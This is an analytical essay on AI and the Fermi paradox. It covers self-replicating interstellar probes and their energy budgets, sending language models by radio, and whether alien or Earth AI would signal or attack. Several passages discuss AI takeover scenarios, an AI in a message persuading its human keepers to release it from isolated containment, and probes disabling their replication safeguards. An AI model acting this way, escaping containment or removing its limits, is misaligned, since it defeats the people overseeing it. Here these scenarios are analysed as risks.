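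The Moon is a more promising place to look for traces of past probes. A thorium reactor turns thorium into uranium-233, which splits into other elements, including neodymium and barium. A patch of ground with too little thorium compared with neodymium-144 or barium-137 could therefore be the site of an old reactor. In 1972 French nuclear scientists used similar evidence to discover that a natural reactor had run in Gabon 1.8 billion years ago. Uranium from there contained too little of the isotope that reactors burn. Looking for the machinery itself would be less promising, because small impacts would destroy and bury anything on the lunar surface within tens or hundreds of millions of years. Jupiter would be no help, because we would have to measure its helium-3 to about one part in a trillion to notice that a starship had taken some.

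Ellery also suggests that a probe might bury a gift on the Moon, perhaps a universal constructor, in exchange for the material it used. He supports this with studies of fairness in chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, but these seem to be weak evidence for how a machine from another star would behave.

These later findings weaken a claim Ellery made earlier. In 2022 he argued that because humans are already developing self-replication, any technological species elsewhere would do so too, and that the lack of evidence for it means there are no such species. If visits leave traces that are so hard to find, however, a lack of evidence can't tell us much until somebody has looked in the right way. (The searches so far come later.)

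### Ivliev's threshold

Ivliev tries to say at what stage a civilisation becomes able to do this. He calls the stage "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning that a civilisation can maintain and extend its industry and computing beyond its home planet with little biological involvement. It requires six capabilities:

- AI that can plan and manage long operations in space without constant supervision
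- robots that can build, maintain, salvage and, to some extent, repair themselves
- the use of local ice, metals and soil as supplies
- the manufacture of at least some critical components away from the home planet, including some computer parts
- computers and archives that can run for centuries on local energy
- the ability to launch probes to nearby stars with a reasonable chance of arrival

Only the last of these is specific to interstellar travel. The first five would also be useful for mining asteroids or running factories in orbit, so a civilisation could acquire most of what it needs to reach other stars without planning to.

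Ivliev's probes could repair themselves, scavenge, carry spare modules and send out a few successors from a well-established base, and they wouldn't need to copy themselves perfectly. This threshold is easier to reach than Tipler's, but it leaves open how a base would keep going once it ran out of parts it couldn't make.

### The energy of a small probe

Ivliev's main example is a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light, or 3 million metres per second. Its kinetic energy is

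E = ½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Ivliev compares this to a few hours of output from a square kilometre of solar collector at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would really take about nine hours, even if the collector wasted nothing, but the point stands.

A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light covers 100 light-years in 10,000 years. Without stops, it would cross the 100,000 light-years of the Galactic disk in 10 million years, which is 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy's age. If probes move in hops of 10 light-years and each new base needs 1,000 years before it launches the next probe, the crossing takes 20 million years. With stops of 100,000 years, it takes about a billion years.

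A civilisation could start by launching just one probe a year. There are roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, so it could send a probe to each of them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe leads to two or three more, and those do the same, Ivliev expects between a million and a billion machines within a few million years. A billion would be enough for about 1 per cent of the Galaxy's stars.

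The weak point is the mass, because Ivliev never shows that a 10-kilogram machine could mine a moon. Ellery's seed factory weighs 1,000 times as much, and Freitas's 45,000 times as much. The table compares the kinetic energy of all three, without engines or fuel, with the 3.2 terawatts that Ellery gives for the world's electricity use.

| Payload | Energy at 1% of light speed | Time to supply it from the world's electricity | Same at 10% of light speed |
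|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Ivliev) | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 14 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 10 tonnes (Ellery's seed) | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ J | 4 hours | 16 days |
| 450 tonnes (Freitas) | 2 × 10¹⁸ J | 1 week | 2 years |

A civilisation with industry across its solar system could supply even the largest of these amounts of energy. Ivliev's conclusion that energy is not the obstacle therefore still holds, although his example makes the task look easier than it is.

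### What the sum leaves out

Launching the probe takes more energy than the probe ends up with as kinetic energy. Suppose a laser pushes the probe by shining on a sail. Light carries very little momentum for its energy, so even with a perfect mirror the beam must deliver c/v times the final kinetic energy, where v is the probe's final speed and c is the speed of light. At 1 per cent of light speed that factor is 100, so the 12.5 gigawatt-hours become 1,250, which is less than half an hour of the world's electricity generation. This figure doesn't include the energy needed to accelerate the sail itself or the losses in the laser.

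Braking is much more serious. A probe that only flies past a star can take pictures, but it can't mine anything, and there is no laser at the other end to slow it down. If it carries a rocket, the mass it needs at the start of braking is

m₀ = m × e^(v/u)

where m is the mass that arrives and u is the speed of the exhaust. With an exhaust speed of 100 kilometres per second, which would be good for an ion engine, v/u is 30 and the 10-kilogram probe would need about 10¹⁴ kilograms of propellant. With a fusion exhaust at 10,000 kilometres per second it would need only 3.5 kilograms, but nobody knows how to build a fusion engine that small. One alternative is a magnetic sail, which makes a large magnetic field and uses it to drag against the thin gas between the stars. It needs no propellant, though it does add mass, and the probe must still shed its last speed near the star.

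Dust is a danger at these speeds. A grain that weighs a millionth of a gram would hit the probe with 4,500 joules, more than a typical rifle bullet. Grains that large are rare, but the chance of hitting one grows over a flight of many light-years, and a 10-kilogram probe can't carry much shielding.

The machine must still work when it arrives. Ellery estimates that a probe needs to work for at least 200 years to reach a habitable planet some 20 light-years away at 10 per cent of light speed. At Ivliev's speed, the trip would take 2,000 years. The probe also needs power for repairs along the way. The plutonium in the Voyager spacecraft loses half its heat every 88 years, so at Ivliev's speed a similar supply would give about 4 per cent of its original heat by the time the probe reached the nearest star. Uranium-233 would last, with a half-life of 160,000 years, but a reactor would weigh far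 more than 10 kilograms.

No law of physics rules out solving these problems, and a civilisation could solve several of them with a heavier probe, since energy is plentiful. But the problems suggest that a real probe would look more like Ellery's or Freitas's design than Ivliev's.

### Uncontrolled replication

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied to Tipler that his position was solipsistic, because it made humanity the only technological civilisation. They also thought that self-replicating probes would be too dangerous to build. According to Ellery's summary, they argued that unchecked probes would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations and then consume each other. If the number of probes doubled each generation, one probe would become about 10⁴⁵ after 150 generations. At 10 kilograms each, these would weigh 10⁴⁶ kilograms, while all the stars in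 the Galaxy weigh about 10⁴¹ kilograms. The probes would run out of material long before then, but only after using everything they could.

Sagan and Newman inferred that a sensible civilisation would not build self-replicating probes. Their argument is open to Hart's objection because it requires every civilisation to be sensible. Ivliev argues instead that the danger is a reason to build probes with limits. A base might make only two or three successors, audit each one and follow fixed rules for when to stop. Ellery adds codes that detect and correct copying errors, and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how many times a human cell can divide.

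Bounded replication is a fair answer, but it has drawbacks that neither of them works out. One is that limiting the number of generations also limits range. If a family of probes may copy itself for only 50 generations and each hop is 10 light-years, it can never get more than 500 light-years from home. Crossing the Galaxy within 50 generations would require hops averaging 2,000 light-years, and a hop of that length takes 200,000 years at Ivliev's speed. A rule that forbids copying where a working probe already exists would limit numbers without limiting distance, but it wouldn't stop the probes from spreading.

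Ivliev also says that the launching civilisation keeps the authority to shut down each base. But an order to a base 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and the base may have had several generations of descendants by then, so in practice the limits on what a base does have to be built into the machine.

Limits on replication also have to hold in practically every copy, because a probe that loses its limit will keep multiplying. If there are a billion probes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its limit, about a thousand will do so. If each probe instead has three independent safeguards, each with the same chance of failure, the chance that all three fail in a given probe is 10⁻¹⁸, and the expected number of runaways among a billion probes falls to 10⁻⁹. This works only if the safeguards are independent, and an intelligent machine that tried to remove one might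 well be able to remove all three.

Ellery also considers what would happen if some probes evolved to prey on others. In simple mathematical models, predator and prey populations rise and fall in cycles, so he concludes that predators wouldn't necessarily wipe the probes out. Tipler's argument may therefore still hold.

### Gaps in the spread

Geoffrey Landis, a physicist at NASA, objected in 1998 that settlement might not reach everywhere. In his model, settlers can travel only a limited distance, and each colony either founds others or never does. The model is based on percolation, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. The liquid can soak all the way through or wet only a few patches, depending on how many pores connect.

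In one model, the stars sit on a cubic grid, each with six neighbours, and every colony has the same probability of sending out settlers. If that probability is less than about 0.31, every group of colonies eventually stops growing because the colonies at its edge don't send out settlers. If it is somewhat higher, settlement can continue forever but leaves large empty regions, and we might live in one. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found similar gaps when they modelled moving stars and colonies that die out.

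Ellery replies that these models describe settlement by colonies, which may not want to move on, whereas probes are programmed to keep exploring. Probes also need only raw material, and Ellery argues that most stars in the Galactic disk have enough heavy elements to form planets or asteroids that could supply it. Expansion then continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail.

There is something to this, and the numbers help to show why. For probes, p is the chance that a given neighbouring star ends up with a working base. If a single probe succeeds with probability q, and a base sends k probes to that star, then

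p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.1, one probe gives p = 0.1, far below the threshold. Four probes give 0.34, just above it, and 20 give 0.88. A factory that can make cheap copies can therefore make up for a low success rate by sending more probes. Human colonies would find this much harder to do.

But the formula holds only if failures are independent, and copies share a design. A fault that appears after 50,000 years, or an overly broad instruction to stop, could end the spread everywhere at about the same time. Generation limits would end it deliberately. Percolation is still a weaker objection to probes than to colonists, but a civilisation that heeds Sagan and Newman's warning may reintroduce the gaps.

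### How far off this is

Ivliev places humanity in an early stage before the threshold. We have crewed stations in orbit, robots on other planets, and prototypes that extract useful materials from local resources. But no machine can yet copy or maintain itself beyond Earth without supplies from home. No AI has run a facility in space on its own for decades, and nobody can launch a probe with a reasonable chance of reaching another star.

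The hardware demonstrated so far is modest. Ellery's group has 3D-printed electric motors, which nearly every moving machine needs, and Ellery describes a way to print circuits for neural networks from similar materials. A 2002 experiment demonstrated some of the self-assembly that a replicating lunar rover would need. This is still far from a factory that makes its own excavators, reactors and chips from rock, so the word "imminent" in the title of Ellery's 2022 paper seems optimistic.

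Companies are starting to work on some of the technology that probes would need. Ivliev points to Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026. It would make most of its chips for use in orbit. Ivliev also points to SpaceX's plans for up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX has also talked about making solar panels on the Moon. Ivliev describes these projects as commercial ambitions that nobody has yet shown to work. They would also depend on the Earth for a long time, so they would test computing in space much sooner than they would test closure.

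The AI may not be ready either. In 2025 Ellery argued that large language models are poorly suited to a probe because they learn from text and don't act in the physical world. He expects a combination of neural networks and explicit symbolic reasoning to do better. He also wants the probe's AI to be capable enough to run a factory but too restricted to do harm. This is difficult to achieve because the AI must handle unforeseen problems without help.

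Ivliev estimates that the threshold is 50 to 200 years away. He calls the estimate heuristic and doesn't derive it from rates of progress in the six capabilities, so it should carry little weight as a forecast. The date makes almost no difference to the Great Silence. A civilisation that reached our present stage a billion years ago would still have had nearly a billion years to send probes, even if it took 20,000 years to cross the threshold instead of 200.

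## How AI could send and answer interstellar signals

Radio avoids most of the problems of probes. A signal takes 100 years to cross the 100 light-years that would take Ivliev's probe 10,000, and it doesn't have to brake at the other end. But radio is too slow for conversation at such distances. A civilisation that sends a question 100 light-years gets the answer after 200 years at the earliest, and ten questions that each depend on the last answer take at least 2,000 years. If Garrett is right that civilisations communicate for only 100 to 200 years, two of them would have to live within 50 to 100 light-years of each other to exchange a question and an answer. A galaxy with one or two such civilisations would hardly ever have them that close together.

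An AI could spare listeners the delay by travelling to them and answering for its makers. It could travel aboard a probe or as a program inside a radio message. Either way, the listeners would wait seconds or hours for an answer. The makers would gain much less, because whatever their AI learned would still take 100 years to get home.

### Bracewell's messenger probe

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed the first version of this idea in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960), before anyone had completed a radio search. He supposed that the nearest advanced civilisation was 100 light-years away, with about 1,000 likely stars within that range and no reason to single out ours. He doubted that it would run a thousand transmitters, each of well over a megawatt, for many years. Instead, it might put a modest probe, powered by starlight, into orbit around each star.

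The probe would listen for radio signals and repeat them, so people on Earth would hear echoes, delayed by seconds or minutes, on a wavelength they already used. They would send the echo back to show that they had noticed. After some tests of the link, the probe would start its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation. Bracewell proposed giving it a large store of information and "a complex computer" so that it could converse, and suggested that we could teach it our language with a pictorial dictionary. He also mentioned unexplained radio echoes from the 1920s. Centauri Dreams' *Thinking About Bracewell Probes* (2026) describes a later claim, since refuted by others, that these came from a probe.

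Bracewell worked out how the chances of contact depend on how long civilisations last. He assumed that a likely star takes 5 billion years on average to produce one. If it then lasts L years, the share of likely stars that have a civilisation at any given time is

p = L / (5 × 10⁹)

With 10 billion suitable stars in the Galaxy, a civilisation lifetime (L) of 5 million years gives 10 million civilisations, the nearest about 100 light-years away. A lifetime of 500 years gives 1,000 civilisations, the nearest 2,000 light-years away. In the second case, a civilisation would have died out long before its first message arrived. Its probe might still be active, because a machine that runs on starlight could outlast its makers, as a reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out.

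In *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, Freitas (1983) argued that spacecraft are better than radio for communication as well as exploration. A probe can study a planet before deciding whether to make contact, and it doesn't reveal where it came from. But if its makers launched it only after detecting our radio signals, it would probably arrive thousands of years later. They would have to send it before we invented radio and build it to wait, possibly for many millions of years.

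### A language model in a radio message

Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* proposes the second version. Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, want to transmit a large language model, an AI trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The receivers would learn one of our languages and ask the model questions. The article's example is Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (numbers learned in training). It takes up about 130 gigabytes. According to the article, an interstellar link using current technology would carry about 100 bits a second.

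As an illustration, the time needed to send the full model at that rate is

130 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 = 1.04 × 10¹² bits

1.04 × 10¹² / 100 = 1.04 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 330 years

The article says that quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, could shrink the model to a few gigabytes without hurting its performance, and that sending it would take less than 20 years. This seems too optimistic for a model of that size, because 20 years at 100 bits a second is enough for only 7.9 gigabytes. That is less than one bit per parameter, while engineers often use four. A smaller model would fit but would know less.

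| Message | Size | Time at 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message of 1974 | 1,679 bits | 17 seconds |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 4 gigabytes | 10 years |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 35 gigabytes | 89 years |
| Llama-3-70B at full size | 130 gigabytes | 330 years |

The article applies this rate to Alpha Centauri, a little over four light-years away. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the same equipment would deliver roughly 500 times less power to a star 100 light-years away. If the bit rate fell in proportion, even the 4-gigabyte model would take about 5,000 years to send. A more powerful transmitter could make up for this. Marchis and López-Francos suggest combining many lasers, or using the Sun's gravity as a lens, which would require a probe far beyond Pluto. At the full rate, the 4-gigabyte model would arrive after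 110 years, and the recipients could then get immediate answers to their questions.

They also suggest putting a rugged computer with a language model on every space mission, which would make each spacecraft a simple Bracewell probe. *Artificial Ambassadors*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and proposes that one model fly the probe, store human culture and talk to anyone it meets. Chips with a model built into them already exist, but the essay estimates that they would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller to fit on a probe weighing a few grams. The essay also praises language models as a way to compress data, citing a Google DeepMind experiment in which one reduced text to 8.3 per cent of its original size. That figure excludes the model itself, which the receiver would need to recover the text.

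BGR, a technology news site, objects that language models make things up. These errors would matter more in an interstellar message than on Earth, because the receiver would have nothing to check the answers against. The model would also be at least a century out of date when it reached a planet 100 light-years away, and the receiver couldn't learn from it whether its makers were still alive.

### What the receiver would have to work out

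A sender would want to compress a long message and add error-correcting codes, which let the receiver repair damaged parts without asking for a repeat. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, points out that both steps make the data look like random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the methods. He therefore suggests mixing in a plain introduction that teaches a simple programming language. To use a language model, the receiver would have to do roughly the following:

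1. Find the basic symbols and put the segments in order, since it would probably not catch the message from the start.
2. Learn the signs for arithmetic from examples. If 1 ? 1 = 2 and 1 ? 2 = 3, the unknown sign means addition.
3. Learn the signs for comparing numbers, choosing between steps, storing values and defining functions.
4. Build an interpreter, a program that carries out these instructions on the receiver's own machines.
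5. Use the sender's programs to correct errors and decompress the rest.
6. Run the model and learn the human language it uses.

The first five steps need little common ground beyond arithmetic and computing. CosmicOS, which Paul Fitzpatrick designed at MIT, builds a complete programming language from four symbols: 0, 1 and a pair of brackets. Small programs could be useful long before a language model arrived. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most important objects in a solar system would fit in less than 100 kilobytes, which would take at most a little over two hours to send at 100 bits a second.

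The sixth step is much harder. A receiver could run the model perfectly and understand nothing, because the model would answer in words and explain those words with other words. Pictures might help to connect words with things, but aliens might not understand our pictures, even if they can see. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, which studies how to send such messages, told Scientific American that "there is so much culture embedded in the way we represent objects".

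Tests on Earth can't settle the matter. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, describes a simulation in which researchers treated the Arecibo message as an unknown signal and correctly inferred that it was a two-dimensional picture. In the SETI Decrypt Challenge, scientists and members of the public tried to decode a mock message of 1,902,341 bits, a number whose factors, 7 × 359 × 757, were a clue to how to arrange the bits as images. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), the report on the challenge, acknowledges that a truly blind test is impossible because it would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently. Arranging bits in a grid is also much simpler than questioning a language model.

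A capable probe would make communication easier, since it could study our broadcasts and translate them itself. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023) raises the possibility that first contact will be between an alien machine and one of ours, and asks whether ours would tell us what it learned.

### Whether a machine civilisation would signal

Bracewell thought that a thousand transmitters would be too much trouble. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, disagrees. He imagines a civilisation that does its "technological best" to make contact. It uses large space telescopes to find perhaps 600 promising planets within 650 light-years, and points a 60-megawatt beam at each one. A solar collector 200 metres on a side, close to the civilisation's star, could power each beam continuously. An old civilisation could easily afford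 this, so the question is whether it would want to. (The limits he derives from not having seen such beams come later, and they apply only to civilisations that are trying hard to make contact.)

Zuckerman calls AI a "wild card" and describes three paths:

- AI helps a biological species that stays in control.
- AI and the biological species develop in parallel, and the interests of both still matter.
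- AI takes over and biology becomes insignificant.

On the first path, the makers decide whether to signal, and AI makes signalling easier for them. On the second, the makers and the machines might each want contact or try to prevent it. On the third, the machines have replaced their makers, so the decision depends on what the machines want.

Zuckerman thinks that interest in communication "might well persist" even then, if the makers can train their AI to be conscious and to have emotions such as curiosity. He doesn't show that anyone could do this. The curiosity would also have to survive the takeover and any later changes the AI made to itself. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew, so even if he is right, a curious AI might not be friendly.

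But his condition may be stronger than necessary. Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a machine could seek knowledge without being conscious or feeling anything, because knowledge is useful for almost any goal. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* adopts a similar principle from the historian Steven Dick, who held that maintaining and improving knowledge is the main force behind cultural evolution.

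A machine could study us with telescopes or a silent probe, without talking to us. It would need to transmit only to influence us or to learn something that it couldn't find out by watching. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that biological motives will become largely irrelevant once machines succeed their makers. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Carl Sagan's suggestion that very advanced societies talk to their equals and have no more interest in communicating with us than we have in communicating with bacteria. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) doubts that the wish for contact is universal even among living species.

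It is also unclear how much the delay would bother a machine. Zuckerman compares a 10,000-year voyage by a civilisation that lasts a billion years to a third of a day in a human life. On the same scale, a 200-year exchange of messages takes about ten minutes. But to a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, 200 years might seem like 200,000. If so, it would have a good reason to send a probe or a program to talk for it.

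Machines might send some signals without being curious themselves. *Searching for Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) describes a beacon that a civilisation builds out of pride and that robots keep running after that civilisation is extinct. The robots would only need to keep to their task.

### Naudé's argument that contact is dangerous

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) thinks we should hope that other civilisations don't notice us. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI. He expects AI on Earth to reach general intelligence, improve itself rapidly, and end up as a single power that runs the world and later spreads through the Galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same should happen elsewhere, and some civilisations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

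Naudé then gives two reasons to think that such an AI would be a threat. The first is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, which holds that civilisations hide because any of them might destroy the others. None can be sure of another's intentions, and a weaker one might suddenly overtake a stronger one. Naudé models this as a simple game in which Earth either broadcasts or stays silent. If it broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. If they strike, Earth's payoff is -1 and theirs is positive, because they have removed a possible future enemy. Every other outcome is worth 0 to both sides. The aliens would therefore strike if Earth broadcast, so Earth does best to stay silent.

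The payoffs do nearly all the work here. Let g be what the aliens gain by removing a possible enemy, c the cost and risk of striking, and b the benefit of peaceful contact. They should strike only if

g − c > b

Naudé sets b and c to zero, so they strike whenever g is positive. But he also says that an attacker would have to be careful not to reveal its position, which is a reason to set c above zero. An AI that had already spread to many stars might have little to fear from us, in which case g would be small.

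Naudé's second reason is competition for resources. Natural selection may favour civilisations that expand, and even a peaceful one might want to settle nearby systems before a rival does. An alien AI could therefore want our solar system whether or not we had sent it anything. He admits that both arguments may project human motives onto machines. Other researchers he cites think that superintelligent AIs might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other, and that a society that can make whatever it needs from local material would have no reason to conquer anyone.

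Naudé concludes that we should keep radio silence and speed up AI development, because we may need AI for our defence. The second recommendation is hard to accept. He cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years, and a century spent making AI safer would take up only one five-millionth of that time. If a hostile AI is already nearby and has a head start of millions of years, developing our own a few decades sooner would hardly narrow the gap.

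### Whether anyone can make a message safe

Naudé mentions the possibility that a hostile civilisation could attack by sending a program instead of coming here. Turchin, in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, traces this idea to Fred Hoyle's story *A for Andromeda*. Listening could therefore be dangerous too. One view in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that sending messages is much less likely to cause harm than receiving them, though sending has had far more attention.

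Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe. People could study a simple picture on paper, but a large or compressed message needs a computer, and decompressing it may mean running the sender's instructions. If the message contained an AI, a government could run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. People would still have to talk to the AI to benefit from it, and it might persuade them to give it more freedom, for instance by offering a cure for cancer or winning over the public.

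Hippke and Learned conclude that an AI with some chance of escape in every period will eventually get out. Sotos makes the same calculation with a constant yearly risk, and both arguments have the same weakness, because the risk may not stay constant. People might get better at containing the AI, or might not keep running it for long. They could switch it off after a week, although Hippke and Learned might reply that people would by then have become attached to what it offered.

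Another reply, from a reader of McConnell's article, is that alien code couldn't infect our computers by itself, because the sender wouldn't know what instructions they use. The code would become a working program only after people had translated it and chosen to run it. People could also read only the simple parts of a message, but everyone would have to show restraint, which seems unlikely. Amateurs could record a repeating signal themselves, and under the international declaration on what to do after a detection, scientists should share their recordings.

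Nobody knows how many messages would be hostile. Turchin thinks the share of dangerous ones could be high, but he doesn't want to ban the search and thinks a message might even save us. Malicious messages would have an advantage if each victim passed them on. *Could a single alien message destroy us?* includes the more hopeful argument that if we committed to sending only friendly messages, we could expect many civilisations in our position to have done the same.

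Despite their paper's title, Hippke and Learned "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. But they think we should send only text, pictures and music in simple formats, and no code, which rules out the language model that Marchis and López-Francos want to send. A cautious receiver couldn't tell what the model would do by inspecting its billions of parameters, and might well delete it.

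### A warning about AI from Earth

The danger could also come from Earth. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, another LessWrong post, proposes telling other civilisations that Earth may soon build a superintelligence it can't control. Such an AI might spread faster by radio than by ship, if it could get others to run its code. The warning would tell them not to run or build anything from a message from Earth until they had made sure a hostile AI hadn't sent it.

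The main hope in the post is that this would help humanity. If the AI expected other civilisations to be on their guard, it would have less to gain from taking over and might be less willing to risk it. The message could also include a request to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us. The post lists two drawbacks. Other civilisations might distrust us even if our AI turned out well, and the idea might seem odd enough to discredit people who work on AI safety.

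Some readers also objected that the warning would help only civilisations advanced enough to receive it but not yet advanced enough to know the danger, a stage that might last just a couple of centuries. Others worried that it would reveal our position, or give a civilisation the idea of building AI. The post replies that anyone able to harm us has probably known for a long time that Earth has life, because its atmosphere has shown chemical signs of it for hundreds of millions of years. This is a reasonable answer if aliens would destroy any planet with life, but less so if they attack only when they detect technology.

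The choice of target is another problem. The post suggests the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, because distant civilisations would gain the most time. If the warning stopped them from running the AI's code, the AI would have to send ships. At 90 per cent of light speed, these would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning. But a link that carries 100 bits a second to Alpha Centauri would carry about one bit a century to a similar receiver in Andromeda. Supporters assume that advanced civilisations have enormous receivers. Supporters also could not point to any test of whether strangers can understand CosmicOS, the language the post suggests for the warning.

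The warning might influence an AI on Earth even if nobody ever received it, as long as the AI thought somebody might. However, the AI would also know about the Great Silence, and if it concluded that the Galaxy was empty, the warning would give it no reason to hold back.

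## The case that AI civilisations survive but are not seen

An AI that heard nothing from other stars could be wrong to conclude that the Galaxy is empty. Civilisations might last for billions of years without our noticing them, either because their technology soon changes into something we can't detect or because they don't want to spread or send signals. Garrett turned to the first explanation a year after he proposed that AI destroys civilisations. Other writers think machines would have no motive to spread or send signals.

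### Garrett's detection window

In 1973 Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation a thousand years ahead of ours might be beyond a "communication horizon". Its technology would be too different from ours, and it might not care to talk to us. Garrett's 2025 paper *Blink and you'll miss it* replaces the fixed thousand years with a period that depends on how fast technology advances.

Garrett gives a civilisation a technological level K that grows exponentially:

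K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

where K₀ is the starting level and α is the rate of growth. We can detect the civilisation only while K lies between two limits. Below K_min its signals are too weak to cross interstellar distances, and above K_max it uses methods that we don't know how to look for. It reaches any level K after a time ln(K/K₀)/α, so the time it spends between the limits is

τ = ln(K_max/K_min) / α, with α = ln 2 / doubling time

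This detection window, τ, equals the number of doublings between the two limits multiplied by the time each doubling takes. Garrett guesses that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which is about 20 doublings. He then replaces L with τ in the Drake equation and keeps the same optimistic values as before, so the number of detectable civilisations is N = 0.01 × τ.

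| Pace of technology | Doubling time | Detection window | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, as on Earth before 1900 | 100 years | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| Moderate, as in the mid-20th century | 25 years | about 500 years | 5 |
| Rapid, driven by AI | 5 years | about 100 years | 1 |
| Superintelligence that improves itself | 1 year | about 20 years | 0.2 |

The length of the window depends much less on the millionfold guess than on the doubling time. If the true factor were 10¹⁵, the window would last 50 doublings instead of 20, only two and a half times as long.

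It is less clear that a civilisation disappears when it passes K_max. Garrett's example is radio on Earth, which went from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak mobile devices at higher frequencies in less than 50 years. But he also cites simulations, including his own, which indicate that an advanced civilisation could detect the combined leakage from mobile networks and radar, so Earth's radio signature has changed rather than disappeared. K is a single number, and nothing in the mathematics shows that a higher K makes a civilisation harder to see.

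The model also assumes that growth stays exponential, although individual technologies usually improve quickly and then level off. Garrett expects new ones to take over, with AI speeding up all of them, but he accepts that any plateau would lengthen the window.

### A short life or a short window

Garrett's 2024 and 2025 papers both multiply 0.01 by 100 to 200 years and get one or two civilisations, described as communicating in the first paper and detectable in the second. The 2024 paper treats those years as a civilisation's lifetime, so the others are dead, while the 2025 paper treats them as the window in which a civilisation can be detected, so the others may be flourishing. We can't tell from the calculation which has happened. heise's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?* calls the newer theory much more optimistic and notes that nobody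 can currently confirm or refute either.

The two theories do imply very different numbers of civilisations. At Garrett's birth rate of one civilisation a century, a lifetime of 150 years means one or two exist at any time. If civilisations instead survive for a billion years, there are 10 million of them, nearly all far more advanced than we are. A radio survey would find one or two in both cases. But Hart's question about visitors is much harder to answer if there are 10 million, because a change in radio technology doesn't explain why none of them has come here.

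### Beacons, inertia and waste heat

Garrett lists several things that could keep a civilisation visible for longer. One is an old beacon that goes on transmitting after its builders have moved on to other methods. Suppose the usual window is 100 years, but one civilisation in a thousand leaves a beacon that runs for a million years. The average window is then

τ = 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,100 years

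and N rises from 1 to 11. If one in a hundred leaves such a beacon, N is about 100. Garrett can't rule out such beacons but says we might expect to have found them already. He also accepts that an advanced AI might build better radio beacons instead of abandoning radio, which would keep the window open.

The cost of replacing a planet's infrastructure could also extend the window. A civilisation might ban some technologies for safety, or have to start again after a disaster. Growth rates would therefore vary, and searches would mostly find slow-growing civilisations. If half of all civilisations had doubling times of 100 years and half of 5 years, the slow half would make up 95 per cent of those we could detect at any moment.

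Waste heat is a more basic limit, because nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. A million times that would be more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a civilisation couldn't produce that much heat on its home planet and survive there. It would have to stop increasing its energy use or move its industry into space, where the heat might be visible from other stars. A civilisation can therefore vanish in Garrett's way only if its technology improves enormously without a similar increase in its energy use.

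Garrett recommends looking for huge structures around stars, and he thinks these structures could last for millions of years. If so, they would be detectable for just as long. The short detection window he proposes for civilisations therefore explains a lack of radio signals much better than a lack of large-scale engineering.

### Machines with no urge to expand

The historian Steven Dick argued in 2003 that the universe may be largely post-biological. He saw the improvement of knowledge as the main force in cultural evolution, so he expected a species that can build better minds than its own to do so. His argument doesn't explain why we haven't detected any of these civilisations.

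In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio think organic brains are limited in size and processing power, and may already be close to those limits. A technological civilisation's biological phase might last a few thousand years and its machine phase billions, so we would be very unlikely to observe one during that first phase. The machines might prefer to live in deep space.

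Machines that last for billions of years have plenty of time to travel, which seems to make the Fermi paradox worse. Rees and Livio reply that we expect aliens to be aggressive and expansionist because natural selection favoured this behaviour in our ancestors. Machines would not evolve by natural selection, so they need not be expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

The claim that machines need not expand is too weak to explain the silence, because an explanation would require that they almost never do. It is also unclear how Rees and Livio could support that stronger claim, since they say we won't be able to fathom the machines' motives.

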